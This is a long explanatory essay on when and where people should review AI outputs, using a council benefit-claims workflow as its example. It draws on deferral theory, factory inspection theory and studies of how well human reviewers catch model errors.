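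Madras and colleagues call their alternative "learning to defer". In training, the system is scored on the final decision, whether the model or the person made it, so it can learn where each tends to be wrong. They show that the reject option is a special case in which the person's expected loss is the same on every example. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that if all errors count equally and consulting the expert is free, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on that case.

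The council should send a claim to the officer when (h − q)·L is greater than c, the cost of the review, where h is the officer's chance of being right on that claim. Suppose the model is 70% sure about a courier's irregular income. If the officer would be right 72% of the time, the review is worth £4 but costs £5. If the officer can phone the courier and would then be right 90% of the time, the review is worth £40. Access to information that the model lacks can therefore matter more than general expertise.

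Estimating h is difficult. Mozannar and Sontag train their system on samples of the expert's decisions paired with the right answers, and a council may have both for only a few claims. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its analysis doesn't cover missing records, changes in how experts behave, or unavailable experts. A system trained on last year's officers' decisions could send claims to a team that has since lost its specialist in self-employment.

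The simpler rule sometimes costs less in practice. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested several ways to decide when an expert should check a program that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. Chow's rule cost the equivalent of 0.42 reviews per day, including the cost of errors, while two versions of learning to defer cost 1.05 and 1.31. The comparison put learning to defer at a disadvantage because the researchers kept the prediction program fixed. In the full method, the program can also adapt to the expert and concentrate on the cases the expert handles badly.

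Deferral can affect fairness too. Madras and colleagues suggest that if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group, a less biased model should defer to the doctor less often on that group's cases. A council that followed this advice would give some claimants less human review because its officers were biased against them. That might produce more accurate awards, but the council would still need to address that bias.

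Officers' time is limited as well. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) lets the cost of sending a case to an expert vary with the expert's workload. When the queue is long, sending one more claim delays all those behind it. If officers can review only fifty of the hundred doubtful claims, they should take the fifty with the largest expected saving, as Yu and colleagues prove for a fixed review budget. These may not be the fifty with the least certain predictions, because some claims have more at stake.

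### Wrong refusals and wrong awards

So far, L has been the same for every error. In the river study, Yu and colleagues treated missing a dangerously warm day as 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and a false alarm as three times as bad. An expert who is never wrong should then check a "safe" prediction if its chance of error is above 1%, but a "too warm" prediction only if it is above 33%. Separate thresholds can also help when the probabilities are inaccurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's single threshold is then no longer optimal, and reports better results on remote-sensing images with a threshold for each class.

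For the council, unequal harms can reverse the earlier result. Suppose a wrong refusal does £1,000 of harm and a wrong award does £100. The model is wrong in 3% of both refusals and awards, and the officer still catches 60% of errors and overturns 2% of correct outputs. When the officer reviews a refusal, catching an error prevents £1,000 of harm, while overturning a correct refusal creates a wrong award and does £100 of harm. On average, the review prevents £18 of harm and costs £6.94. When the officer reviews an award, catching an error prevents only £100 of harm, while overturning a correct award does £1,000. That review prevents £1.80 of harm on average and costs £24.40.

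When both kinds of error were equally harmful, this officer did more harm than good at a 3% error rate, however high the stakes were. With unequal harms, reviewing refusals is clearly worthwhile and reviewing awards is clearly not. Norfolk divided the work on its crisis fund in the same way.

An estimate of harm depends on who makes it as well as on the method. The American states in Chohlas-Wood's simulation want to avoid a financial penalty, and its data come from households that receive benefits, so families who were wrongly refused don't appear in them. The simulation also doesn't measure delays or burdensome requests for documents, which can harm people whose claims were correct from the start.

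### Harms without a price

L is usually the hardest number to obtain. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls Deming's formula "logically unimpeachable" but points out that the cost of accepting a bad part is mostly damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. Deming himself wrote that no dollar value can be placed on a customer's unhappiness. He suspected that if Japanese manufacturers had relied on cost-benefit analysis in 1949, they would have rejected statistical quality control or still been studying the question.

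The harm of an eviction is harder to price than that of an unhappy customer. The council can avoid choosing an exact figure by calculating the break-even stakes and judging whether the harm is clearly larger or smaller. In the example with equal harms and a 4% error rate, it only has to decide whether a typical error is worse than losing £1,042. Lijo takes this approach to AI tools in general, and reports the cost per error at which a tool stops being worthwhile instead of assuming a cost. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) similarly treats the cost of a review and the inconvenience of a blocked payment as quantities to vary, "not market prices".

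The calculation works when it gives the same answer across all plausible values. If reasonable estimates of the harm range from £500 to £5,000, and the answer changes within that range, the calculation can't settle the question. It also leaves out the view that a claimant is owed a human decision whether or not it is more accurate. Whether a claimant is owed one is partly a legal question.

### Learning the error rate from reviews

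The formula counts only the error a review might correct on that claim. But the council also needs reviews to learn p, which it must know to apply the rule. SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" doesn't mean never inspecting, because the factory must still check enough parts to know that the supplier's process is stable. Baudin would treat even one bad part from a supplier with a nearly perfect record as a sign that something had changed, and would inspect everything until the problem was solved.

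With a confidence threshold, the council gets feedback only on the claims the system sends to people. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies a setting with the same limit. To learn about the other claims, the council needs to review some that the system is confident about, chosen at random, even though most of those reviews are a loss under the formula.

The council needs evidence that a step's error rate is below the break-even rate before it stops reviewing that step. Lijo calculates that for 95% confidence, the number of consecutive correct outputs needed is about three divided by the break-even rate. At a break-even rate of 2.5%, the council needs 119 claims without an error. If an error does £2,000 of harm instead of £200, the break-even rate falls to 0.25% and the council needs nearly 1,200. Lonkar adds that such figures assume independent cases. Fifty payslips from the same warehouse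 provide much less evidence than fifty from different employers, because the software may make the same mistake on all of them.

The officer in the example would be a poor choice for this work. At a 4% error rate, that officer changes about 4.3% of claims, but 44% of those changes are wrong, and the officer misses 40% of the model's errors. A manager who looked only at the number of changes might think the officer was catching almost every error. Lonkar recommends counting four results separately: errors corrected, errors accepted, correct outputs changed, and ambiguous cases passed to someone else to settle. To do that, the council needs another way to establish the right answer, such as a second officer who assesses the claim without seeing what the model or the first officer decided.

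## Where in a chain of steps should the review go?

The break-even rule weighs a review against the errors of a single step. In a chain of steps, a review at one step changes the value of reviewing the others. An officer who checks the income assessment may notice that the software misread a payslip, leaving fewer errors for a separate extraction check to find. A review near the end can catch errors from every earlier step, but the council then has more work to redo. Factories had the same problem long before language models, and researchers had worked out much of the theory by the 1970s.

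### Inspection on a production line

Each stage of a production line adds work to an item and may add a defect. Inspecting early keeps the factory from doing more work on a bad part, while inspecting late can catch defects from more stages. In *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, Lindsay and Bishop (1964) considered both where to place inspectors and what share of the items they should check. They showed that the total cost of inspection and scrap is lowest at a corner, or extreme point, of the set of possible plans. A factory can therefore skip most of the in-between percentages and compare far fewer plans.

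White (1966), in *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, studied production lines that work in batches. Inspectors replace each defective item they find with a good one, and the factory pays for inspections, replacements and any defects that escape. Under certain conditions, the cheapest plan is to inspect either the whole batch or nothing at each stage. Deming's rule for parts from a supplier is also all-or-none, but on a line, the best choice at one stage depends on the choices at the others.

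With two options per stage, three stages allow eight plans and ten stages allow 1,024. Researchers avoid comparing them all by working backwards, a method called dynamic programming. They find the cheapest choice at the last stage for every condition in which items might arrive there, use those answers to find the cheapest choice one stage earlier, and continue to the start. *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* treats this problem as a search for the shortest route on a map. Each possible inspection is a town, and the length of a road is the expected cost of running the line from one inspection to the next, so the shortest route from the start of the line to its end is the cheapest plan.

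Deciding where to inspect is simplest when the inspector catches every defect, because the cost of each stretch between inspections then doesn't depend on the stretches before it. Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, allowed inspectors to make mistakes. They found that the cheapest plan is usually, but not always, to inspect whenever the chance of a defect is above a set level. For a council whose officers miss errors, reviewing claims above a set level of risk is a sensible rule, but it may not be the cheapest one.

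Chevalier and Wein (1997), in *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, applied the theory at a Hewlett-Packard plant. The plant tested the individual components of every circuit board, then the board under simulated working conditions, and then the assembled product. Inspection accounted for about half the manufacturing cost. For three representative types of board, Chevalier and Wein calculated that dropping one or two tests would cut the expected cost of testing, repairs and missed defects by 20%, 23% and 6.5%. The best combination of tests was different for each type. Managers had favored more component testing and less functional testing, but after the analysis the plant dropped the component test for some of its boards.

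The engineers believed that the changes saved a lot of money, but couldn't isolate the effect. Chevalier and Wein also couldn't estimate some of the numbers their full model needed, because the plant had always run all three tests and had no record of how boards would do on a later test without the earlier ones. A council that has always reviewed claims after the recommendation will have a similar gap in its records. It may have to move the review for a small group of claims to find out what happens.

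### A three-step claim

The factory method can be applied to a small version of the housing-benefit claim. Suppose the software introduces new errors in 2% of claims at extraction, 5% at assessment and 1% at recommendation. A review costs £4 and finds every error made so far. Correcting an error costs £10 at the step where it arose plus £40 for each later step, because the council has to redo the work that relied on it. A missed error costs £200. For simplicity, assume no claim contains more than one error. The table shows the average cost per claim for all eight plans.

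| Review after | Officer time | Corrections | Missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No step | £0 | £0 | £16.00 | £16.00 |
| Extraction | £4 | £0.20 | £12.00 | £16.20 |
| Assessment | £4 | £1.50 | £2.00 | £7.50 |
| Recommendation | £4 | £4.40 | £0 | £8.40 |
| Extraction and assessment | £8 | £0.70 | £2.00 | £10.70 |
| Extraction and recommendation | £8 | £2.80 | £0 | £10.80 |
| Assessment and recommendation | £8 | £1.60 | £0 | £9.60 |
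| All three | £12 | £0.80 | £0 | £12.80 |

The cheapest plan is a single review of the judgement about income, before the software recommends an outcome. The officer can then correct the 5% of claims with a new assessment error for £10 each and the 2% with an extraction error for £50 each. The review misses the 1% of claims that go wrong at the recommendation, which cost £200 each. A review after the recommendation would catch those too, but each earlier error would cost £40 more to correct.

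Reviewing only the extraction costs more than reviewing nothing, because a £4 check prevents £3.80 of net loss. If an officer also reviews the assessment, the extraction check is worth even less, because the officer would find the misread figures anyway. Checking them earlier saves only £40 on 2% of claims, or 80p per claim. Automatically comparing each figure with the payslip might cost less than that, but an officer's time wouldn't.

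The best position depends on the error rates and the cost of a missed error. If a better model made assessment errors in fewer than 2.75% of claims, the single review should move to after the recommendation. It should also move there if a missed error cost more than £290, because letting the recommendation errors through would then be too expensive. The example also leaves out false overturns. At the earlier rate of 2%, they would roughly double the cost of each review and further weaken the case for several reviews.

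### How errors build up

Assuming at most one error per claim makes little difference in a chain this short. If errors at the three steps are independent, 7.8% of claims contain at least one, rather than the 8% in the example. The difference grows with the number of steps. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each right 99% of the time. On average, 99 steps are correct, but only about 37% of cases get through without an error. A manager who monitored the accuracy of individual steps could therefore miss that most cases contained an error.

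Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, describe this build-up with a short formula. Let m be the share of cases that are already wrong when they reach a step, g the chance that the step introduces a new error, and ρ the share of inherited errors that a check at the step catches. The share that is wrong afterwards is

g + (1 − g)(1 − ρ)m

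If g, the chance that a step introduces an error, is 5%, then without checks 64% of cases are wrong after twenty steps, and nearly all are wrong in a long enough chain. If a check at every step catches 60% of inherited errors, the share of wrong cases levels off at about 8%, however long the chain is. It can't fall below 5%, because the formula assumes that a check catches only errors from earlier steps. The formula also assumes that each step fails independently, but a model that handles irregular wages incorrectly may make related mistakes at several steps. Anand and Singh tested the formula only in simulations.

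Organisations still have a reason to check only at the end. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, call a run of steps an "AI chain" if a person verifies only the output of the last one. The person spends less time, but the attempt succeeds only if the AI completes every step correctly. They show that it can be worthwhile to give the AI a step that people do better, because the added work of bringing a person in halfway through would outweigh the lost quality. They also found that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it carries out the neighbouring ones. This fits their theory, though it doesn't show that the organisations had counted the errors.

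### Errors that become harder to find

In the claim example, a late review was assumed to find an early error as easily as an early review does. Singh and Pawar (2026) tested this in *The Hallucination Snowball* with a chain of four models that extracted figures from company filings, calculated changes and ratios, wrote a narrative and edited it to produce financial reports. They planted 346 wrong figures straight after the extraction. A model that looked for suspicious claims, without access to the filings, flagged 72.0% of the errors at that point, 60.4% after the calculations, 53.2% after the narrative and 50.9% after the editing. The share found by a simple program that compared numbers with the correct ones also fell, from 91.9% after the extraction to 67.1% after the editing.

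The errors became harder to find because they changed form. A wrong cost figure became a growth rate and then a sentence about rising costs. Similarly, a misread bank balance in the benefit claim becomes "savings above the limit" and then "refuse".

Singh and Pawar also compared checks after every step with a single check at the end, using the same number-matching program. With no checks, 60.7% of the planted errors remained in the final report, compared with 58.4% with the end check and 16.2% with checks after every step. This exaggerates the advantage of checking early, because the process had no way to correct errors flagged at the end, whereas a benefits officer who finds a mistake then can send the claim back. The researchers also planted every error at the first step, so the test can't show where to catch mistakes that arise later. The fall in detection rates is more useful evidence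 for a council, even though the reviewer was a model.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that officers catch 72% of errors at the step where they arise, 60% one step later and 53% two steps later. In the claim example, a review after the assessment then costs £11.36 per claim, and a review after the recommendation costs £12.97. At these catch rates the later review is never cheaper, however much a missed error costs, whereas with a perfect officer it became cheaper once a missed error cost more than £290. An officer reviewing after the recommendation catches most of the recommendation errors but misses slightly more errors overall, because the earlier ones have become harder to see. If a missed error cost more than about £250, the council would do better to add a second review after the recommendation, provided that the second officer didn't tend to miss the same errors as the first.

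Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, reached a different result about which steps matter most. They introduced faults into more than 100 model workflows for reasoning, mathematics and programming, and measured how much worse the final answer became. Faults in the last step did the most damage, then those in the first step, then those in the middle. Later steps could often correct a mistake in the middle, but no step followed the last one to correct its mistakes. Steps that combined several inputs were also more sensitive than others.

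In the claim example, the income assessment needs a review mainly because it produces five of every eight errors, even though its position in the middle of the chain would make it a low priority. It also combines payslips, bank statements and the claim form, and nothing in the later steps would prompt a check of its result. Ro and colleagues' results don't account for how often each step goes wrong, because they measured only how much harm a fault does once it occurs.

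### Work with unstated requirements

A council can write down the rules for a benefit claim in advance, but other work depends on what a particular person wants, which that person may not have fully explained. For example, a housing manager who asks an agent to draft a strategy may realise only after reading the first section that it addresses the wrong readers. The manager's comments at that point both correct the first section and guide the ones that follow.

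Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, ask when a person should review this kind of work if there is time for only a few reviews. They add up the expected error in every part of the finished work and the cost of all the reviews, and look for the schedule with the lowest total. Their result rests on five assumptions:

- What the person wants from a later part does not depend on what the agent drafts before the next review.
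- The expected error in a draft depends only on how many stages have passed since the last review, not on where in the work that review took place.
- This error grows with every stage since the last review.
- A review reduces the error in the stages since the previous review to a fixed fraction of its former size.
- A later review costs more, because the person has more to read.

Under these assumptions, Luo and Ding prove that the gaps between reviews should never get shorter as the work proceeds. They call this the nonuniformity principle. Reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 follow it, because the gaps are one, two and three stages. The theorem doesn't cover the stretch after the last review.

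The gaps widen because of the cost of reading. Suppose a manager plans three reviews and adds one stage to the first gap without changing the other two. All three reviews happen a stage later, so each requires more reading. Adding a stage to the third gap delays only one review. If reading costs nothing, this difference disappears, and Luo and Ding prove that the reviewed gaps should differ by at most one stage. If the cost of reading rises steeply enough, all the reviews should happen in the first few stages. A manager who reads only the new section each time, at about the same cost, therefore has little reason to concentrate reviews at the beginning.

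Luo and Ding also show how to calculate the schedule when the person's requirements drift by a similar random amount at each stage. The manager must estimate how much error a review leaves behind and how the burden of reading another stage compares with that drift. With ten stages and three reviews, the method places the reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9 if each review leaves 20% of the error and the reading burden is fairly light. If each review leaves 70% of the error and the reading burden is about three times as heavy, it places them after stages 1, 3 and 6.

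Luo and Ding tested the principle on two tasks, each with ten stages and three reviews. In one, an agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers from only their titles and abstracts. In the other, it built ten web pages from a short request. A language model played the human reviewer in both. It could see a target that the agent couldn't, which was either the paper's real related-work section or a document describing the intended web page. A model also scored the results from 1 to 10. The table gives mean scores with standard errors.

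| Reviews after stages | Related work: text read (tokens) | Related work: score | Web pages: review cost | Web pages: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.93 ± 0.16 | 0 | 4.36 ± 0.28 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 511 | 4.86 ± 0.18 | 6 | 6.21 ± 0.30 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 819 | 4.94 ± 0.12 | 10 | 7.74 ± 0.21 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1,122 | 5.06 ± 0.18 | 14 | 7.04 ± 0.23 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1,180 | 5.01 ± 0.13 | 15 | 7.56 ± 0.20 |
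| 7, 8, 9 | 1,797 | 5.05 ± 0.12 | 24 | 6.58 ± 0.26 |

Three reviews were clearly better than none on both tasks. For the related-work sections, their timing made little difference. The five schedules scored between 4.86 and 5.06, which is within the error bars. Three reviews near the end scored almost as high as the best schedule, but the reviewer had to read more than three times as much text as with three reviews at the start.

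Timing mattered more for the web pages. Reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 scored well above reviews bunched at the beginning or the end. But nearly evenly spaced reviews, after stages 2, 5 and 8, scored only 0.18 points lower, again within the error bars. These also scored higher than reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9, which follow the principle more closely. The case for widening gaps therefore depends on their lower cost. For the web pages, Luo and Ding defined cost as the sum of the stage numbers at which reviews took place, so later reviews automatically raised it.

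The experiments also leave out much of what makes human review difficult. Human reviewers, unlike a model with the full specification, can tire by the third reading or change their minds about what they want. They might also notice different problems in a finished web page than in its first section. The results support spreading reviews out on some tasks, but they are weak evidence about how a real manager should schedule them.

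### Learning which step failed

A council may also review intermediate steps to find out what is wrong with the software. If tribunals overturn many refusals, the council knows some step is failing but not which one, because a misread payslip and a badly chosen earnings period can both lead to the same refusal. It could try to infer the cause by comparing files from many claims with their final outcomes. Emadi shows this becomes much harder as the number of steps between the error and the outcome grows.

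This is because each step can make good and bad earlier work harder to tell apart. Suppose each step turns 10% of correct files into wrong ones and 10% of wrong files into correct ones. By Emadi's measure, 64% of the signal about an earlier error survives each step, so only 11% is left after five steps. Classical inspection theory assumes that the signal persists, so a factory could work out the quality of any stage by inspecting enough finished products.

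Emadi calls the furthest distance at which outcomes are still informative the critical horizon. It is roughly

ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

Here n is the number of cases with known outcomes, Δ² measures how different a good and a bad result look immediately after the step in question, and η is the share of the signal that survives each later step. In one of Emadi's examples, a factory has 10,000 test wafers from a fifty-stage semiconductor process, and Δ² is 0.2. If 85% of the signal survives each stage, the horizon is about 47 stages, so the factory needs at least one intermediate check. If 90% survives, the horizon is 72 stages and the final test is enough.

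Collecting more outcomes extends the horizon only slowly. Suppose a council knows the right answer for 200 claims, Δ² is 0.1 and half the signal survives each step. The horizon is then about four steps, and each further step back doubles the number of outcomes the council needs. A three-step claim falls within that horizon. If an agent took twenty steps, the council would need about four intermediate checks to learn which parts of the process were failing.

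The signal's decay restarts at each check, so a step needs to be close to the next check rather than to the final outcome. Emadi places the checks to make the hardest step to judge as easy to judge as possible. If every step blurs the signal equally, the best schedule spaces the checks evenly, because a long gap would leave the step at its start hard to judge. In simulations of a twenty-step process with three checks, even spacing reduced the worst error by 40–47% compared with early, late or random checks. The simulated process followed the theory's assumptions, so the result is stronger evidence for the mathematics than for how a real agent would behave.

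If some steps lose more information than others, each check should go as late in the chain as possible before too much information is lost. Checks then cluster around the steps that lose the most. In the benefit claim, that step is probably the assessment, which reduces thirteen different weekly wages to "stable" or "not stable".

### Matching the schedule to the process

The three approaches recommend different schedules because they measure success differently. Inspection theory minimises the total cost of reviews, corrections and missed errors, so it places the review where it removes the most expected harm relative to its cost. Luo and Ding count the remaining errors in every part of the work, because every section of a report or web page reaches the reader. In a benefit claim, by contrast, an untidy intermediate note does no harm if the award is right. Emadi judges a schedule by whether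 the organisation can tell which step produced an error, and leaves out the harm from individual errors.

Inspection theory suits processes that handle many similar cases and have measurable error rates, such as benefit claims, loan applications and invoices. Luo and Ding's second assumption is particularly unrealistic for these processes. The expected error in a claim depends heavily on the step the software is carrying out, since the assessment goes wrong five times as often as the recommendation. An officer's correction to one claim also doesn't guide the software on the next unless someone changes the system.

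Widening the gaps between reviews makes more sense when one person commissions a single long piece of work and can't fully describe it in advance, such as a strategy document or a new website. An early review can then stop the agent from building everything else on a misunderstanding. The argument for widening the gaps is weaker if the person has written a detailed specification, or if later reviews take no longer than earlier ones.

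Evenly spaced checks help find faults in a long process, and they don't have to delay any decisions. A council could have an officer sign off every assessment of fluctuating wages, because review there prevents the most harm. It could also check several steps in a random sample of completed claims to learn where the software fails.

### Before an irreversible action

None of these schedules treats irreversible actions differently. Inspection theory can account for them by raising the cost of a missed error. Suppose a missed error in the three-step example leads to a wrongful refusal that does £1,000 of harm instead of £200. Reviewing after the assessment then costs £15.50 per claim, because errors in the recommendation still get through. Reviewing after the recommendation still costs £8.40, because the officer catches every error before the letter goes out.

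This calculation again assumes an officer who catches every error, which would require the payslips as well as the model's summary. If officers are less reliable and errors have serious consequences, there is reason to review both the assessment and the final decision. The final review can cover only refusals, because the outcome is known by then.

Ro and colleagues found that faults in the last step did the most damage, which supports a review at this point. The same reasoning applies to actions whose only risk is wasted resources. *Agentic AI for Staged Three-Dimensional Finite-Element Tunnel Modelling* (2026) describes agents that build computer simulations of tunnels, with two automatic checks. After the agents set out the geometry, a verifier tests basic features such as the model's boundaries and soil layers, and stops the run if any are wrong. A full audit follows just before the main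 calculation, which starts only if the audit finds no faults. The early check avoids wasted work, and the audit also covers everything the agents have added since.

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined workflows on n8n, a platform for connecting software services, and found that most were designed to pass a language model's output to other services without an explicit human step. By contrast, one invoice-processing workflow looked for duplicates, compared invoices with a database, sent ambiguous cases to a person and waited for an answer. The workflow files show how the services connect, but not how often a wrong output caused harm.

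An irreversible action can come before the last step. An agent handling a benefit claim might email the claimant's employer to ask about overtime, which would reveal that the employee has claimed benefits. The council can correct the assessment later, but it can't undo the disclosure. A review of the final letter would come too late, so an officer would need to approve the email before the agent sent it.

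## Do human reviewers catch the model's errors?

The break-even calculations assumed an officer who catches 60% of the model's errors and changes 2% of its correct outputs into wrong ones. In experiments, some doctors caught about that share of errors and others caught far fewer. The doctors also changed much more than 2% of the correct outputs into wrong ones.

Reviewers can give a model's output too much weight or too little. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it, lowers the catch rate. Giving the output too little weight raises the false overturn rate. The same officer can accept a wrong assessment in one case and reject a correct one in another. Telling officers to trust the software less may therefore only replace wrong acceptances with wrong rejections.

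### Reviewing an analysis or a recommendation

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in which people worked with different amounts of automation. People generally got better results with more automation while it worked. When it failed and they had to do the task themselves, those who had relied on more automation generally did worse. The loss was greatest when the automation had selected an action rather than only analysing information. This fits the earlier argument for keeping people active in the decision.

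If the same holds for benefit claims, an officer who receives "average wage £260, income stable" and then decides the claim should notice a fault more easily than one who receives "refuse". But the evidence is thin. Six of the experiments compared automated analysis with automated choice, and across them the rank correlation between the amount of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, where −1 is the lowest possible value. Only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both used students.

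Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Of those four, only a study of air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own simulator study, licensed nuclear plant operators became more aware of the situation as automation increased. They accept that the 2014 findings may help designers of simple work, but not designers of complex work. A newer experiment, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), fits the original pattern. In simulated air traffic control, people with less automation were faster to resolve conflicts the automation had missed.

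In all these experiments, people take over a task, whereas a benefits officer reads a file. Bail judges do work closer to the officer's. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed the judges' decisions even when the algorithm's risk predictions stayed the same.

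Albright's results are consistent with recommendations changing how risky certain decisions are for the people making them. For example, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if that person commits a crime. An officer who approves a claim marked "refuse" might also worry about being blamed. A council could avoid this by showing the officer the assessed income and the payslips, and hiding the recommended outcome until the officer has settled the income. However, Albright's result shows that recommendations influence decisions, and that influence can improve decisions as well as worsen them.

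### People and AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each compared how well people decided with an AI's help with how well the people and the AI did separately. People with AI did better than people alone, by about 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about 0.23.

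When people alone did better than the AI, combining the two beat either one, by 0.46, but when the AI did better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an officer does at sign-off.

One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an officer who knows irregular wages well will improve decisions more than one who doesn't, even if both spend the same time on each claim.

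*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update of the 2024 analysis, suggests that the problem is not fading. It covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis and all on generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. They again did worse, by 0.35, than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. There had been some reason to think the problem might be fading, because the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when it counted only studies from 2022–23, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes.

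Only 171 of the update's 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure has much less support than the first. The results also varied widely between experiments. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so errors may remain in the data. Still, two largely separate sets of studies now show the same pattern.

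People who can see the steps behind an AI's answer don't necessarily improve on it. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 participants checked facts with an AI whose workflow they could follow step by step. They put some effort into the intermediate steps and didn't accept the AI's advice blindly, but they were right 66% of the time on average, compared with 70% for the AI. Most had little or no background in fact-checking, so trained reviewers might do better.

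In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI used an algorithm from 2019, and its predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's predictions didn't improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average. Their diagnoses got better when the predictions were very confident and worse when they were uncertain.

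The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own views. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray. An officer can make this second mistake with the warehouse worker's claim. The model classifies the income as stable because five payslips average £260. The officer averages the same payslips, gets the same figure, and feels that two separate assessments agree, although neither covers the other eight weeks.

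Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, improved the diagnoses. But Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's prediction with their own information correctly, most cases should go either to a radiologist who doesn't see the prediction or to the AI alone. A council that followed this advice would send doubtful claims to officers without the model's assessment and let the model decide the rest.

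### Catch rates in medical experiments

Averages like these combine the errors reviewers catch with the correct outputs they wrongly change. To separate the two, researchers can give reviewers wrong outputs on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a category for each mammogram on a standard scale of how suspicious it looked. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong.

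The table gives the readers' catch rates and false overturn rates. The last column gives the AI error rate above which a review reduces the number of errors, calculated with the earlier formula, f/(s + f).

| Readers | Wrong suggestions corrected | Correct suggestions changed | Error rate above which review helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 43% |
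| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% |

In the last forty cases, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. At that rate, only the very experienced readers would reduce errors, from 30% to about 29%. Experience more than doubled the share of wrong suggestions that readers caught but hardly changed how often they rejected a correct one.

An accurate system doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, gave five cardiologists 200 heart scans, half of them from patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve. The AI classified all 100 severe cases correctly. Without the AI, the cardiologists often missed one form of the disease, and using it didn't improve their diagnosis rates. With the AI, they referred more patients for further tests, agreed with each other more and finished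 their reports faster, so a hospital that measured only speed and agreement would have considered the system a success.

### The heart-sound trial

A system may work well for months and then start to fail. In a randomised study, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors would notice (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). The study describes its 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The others were 19 resident physicians, usually in their first six years after graduation, and 11 experienced doctors.

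Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and could replay a recording as often as they liked. They learned beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The recordings came in four blocks of ten, and the researchers edited the AI's recommendations so that nine were correct in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

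Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened and gave their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their mind. Psychologists call the second method cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about the case before they see the machine's answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help participants reject wrong recommendations.

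Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI, which was right 90% of the time. In the later blocks, they did better than the failing AI but worse than participants without its help. Cognitive forcing made no difference overall. In the last block, participants who gave their own answer first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

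The initial answers of participants who answered first were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, but these participants then changed correct answers to match the AI. Their confidence in their initial answers fell as the AI deteriorated, sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system. Afterwards, only six of the 48 reported on their own that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

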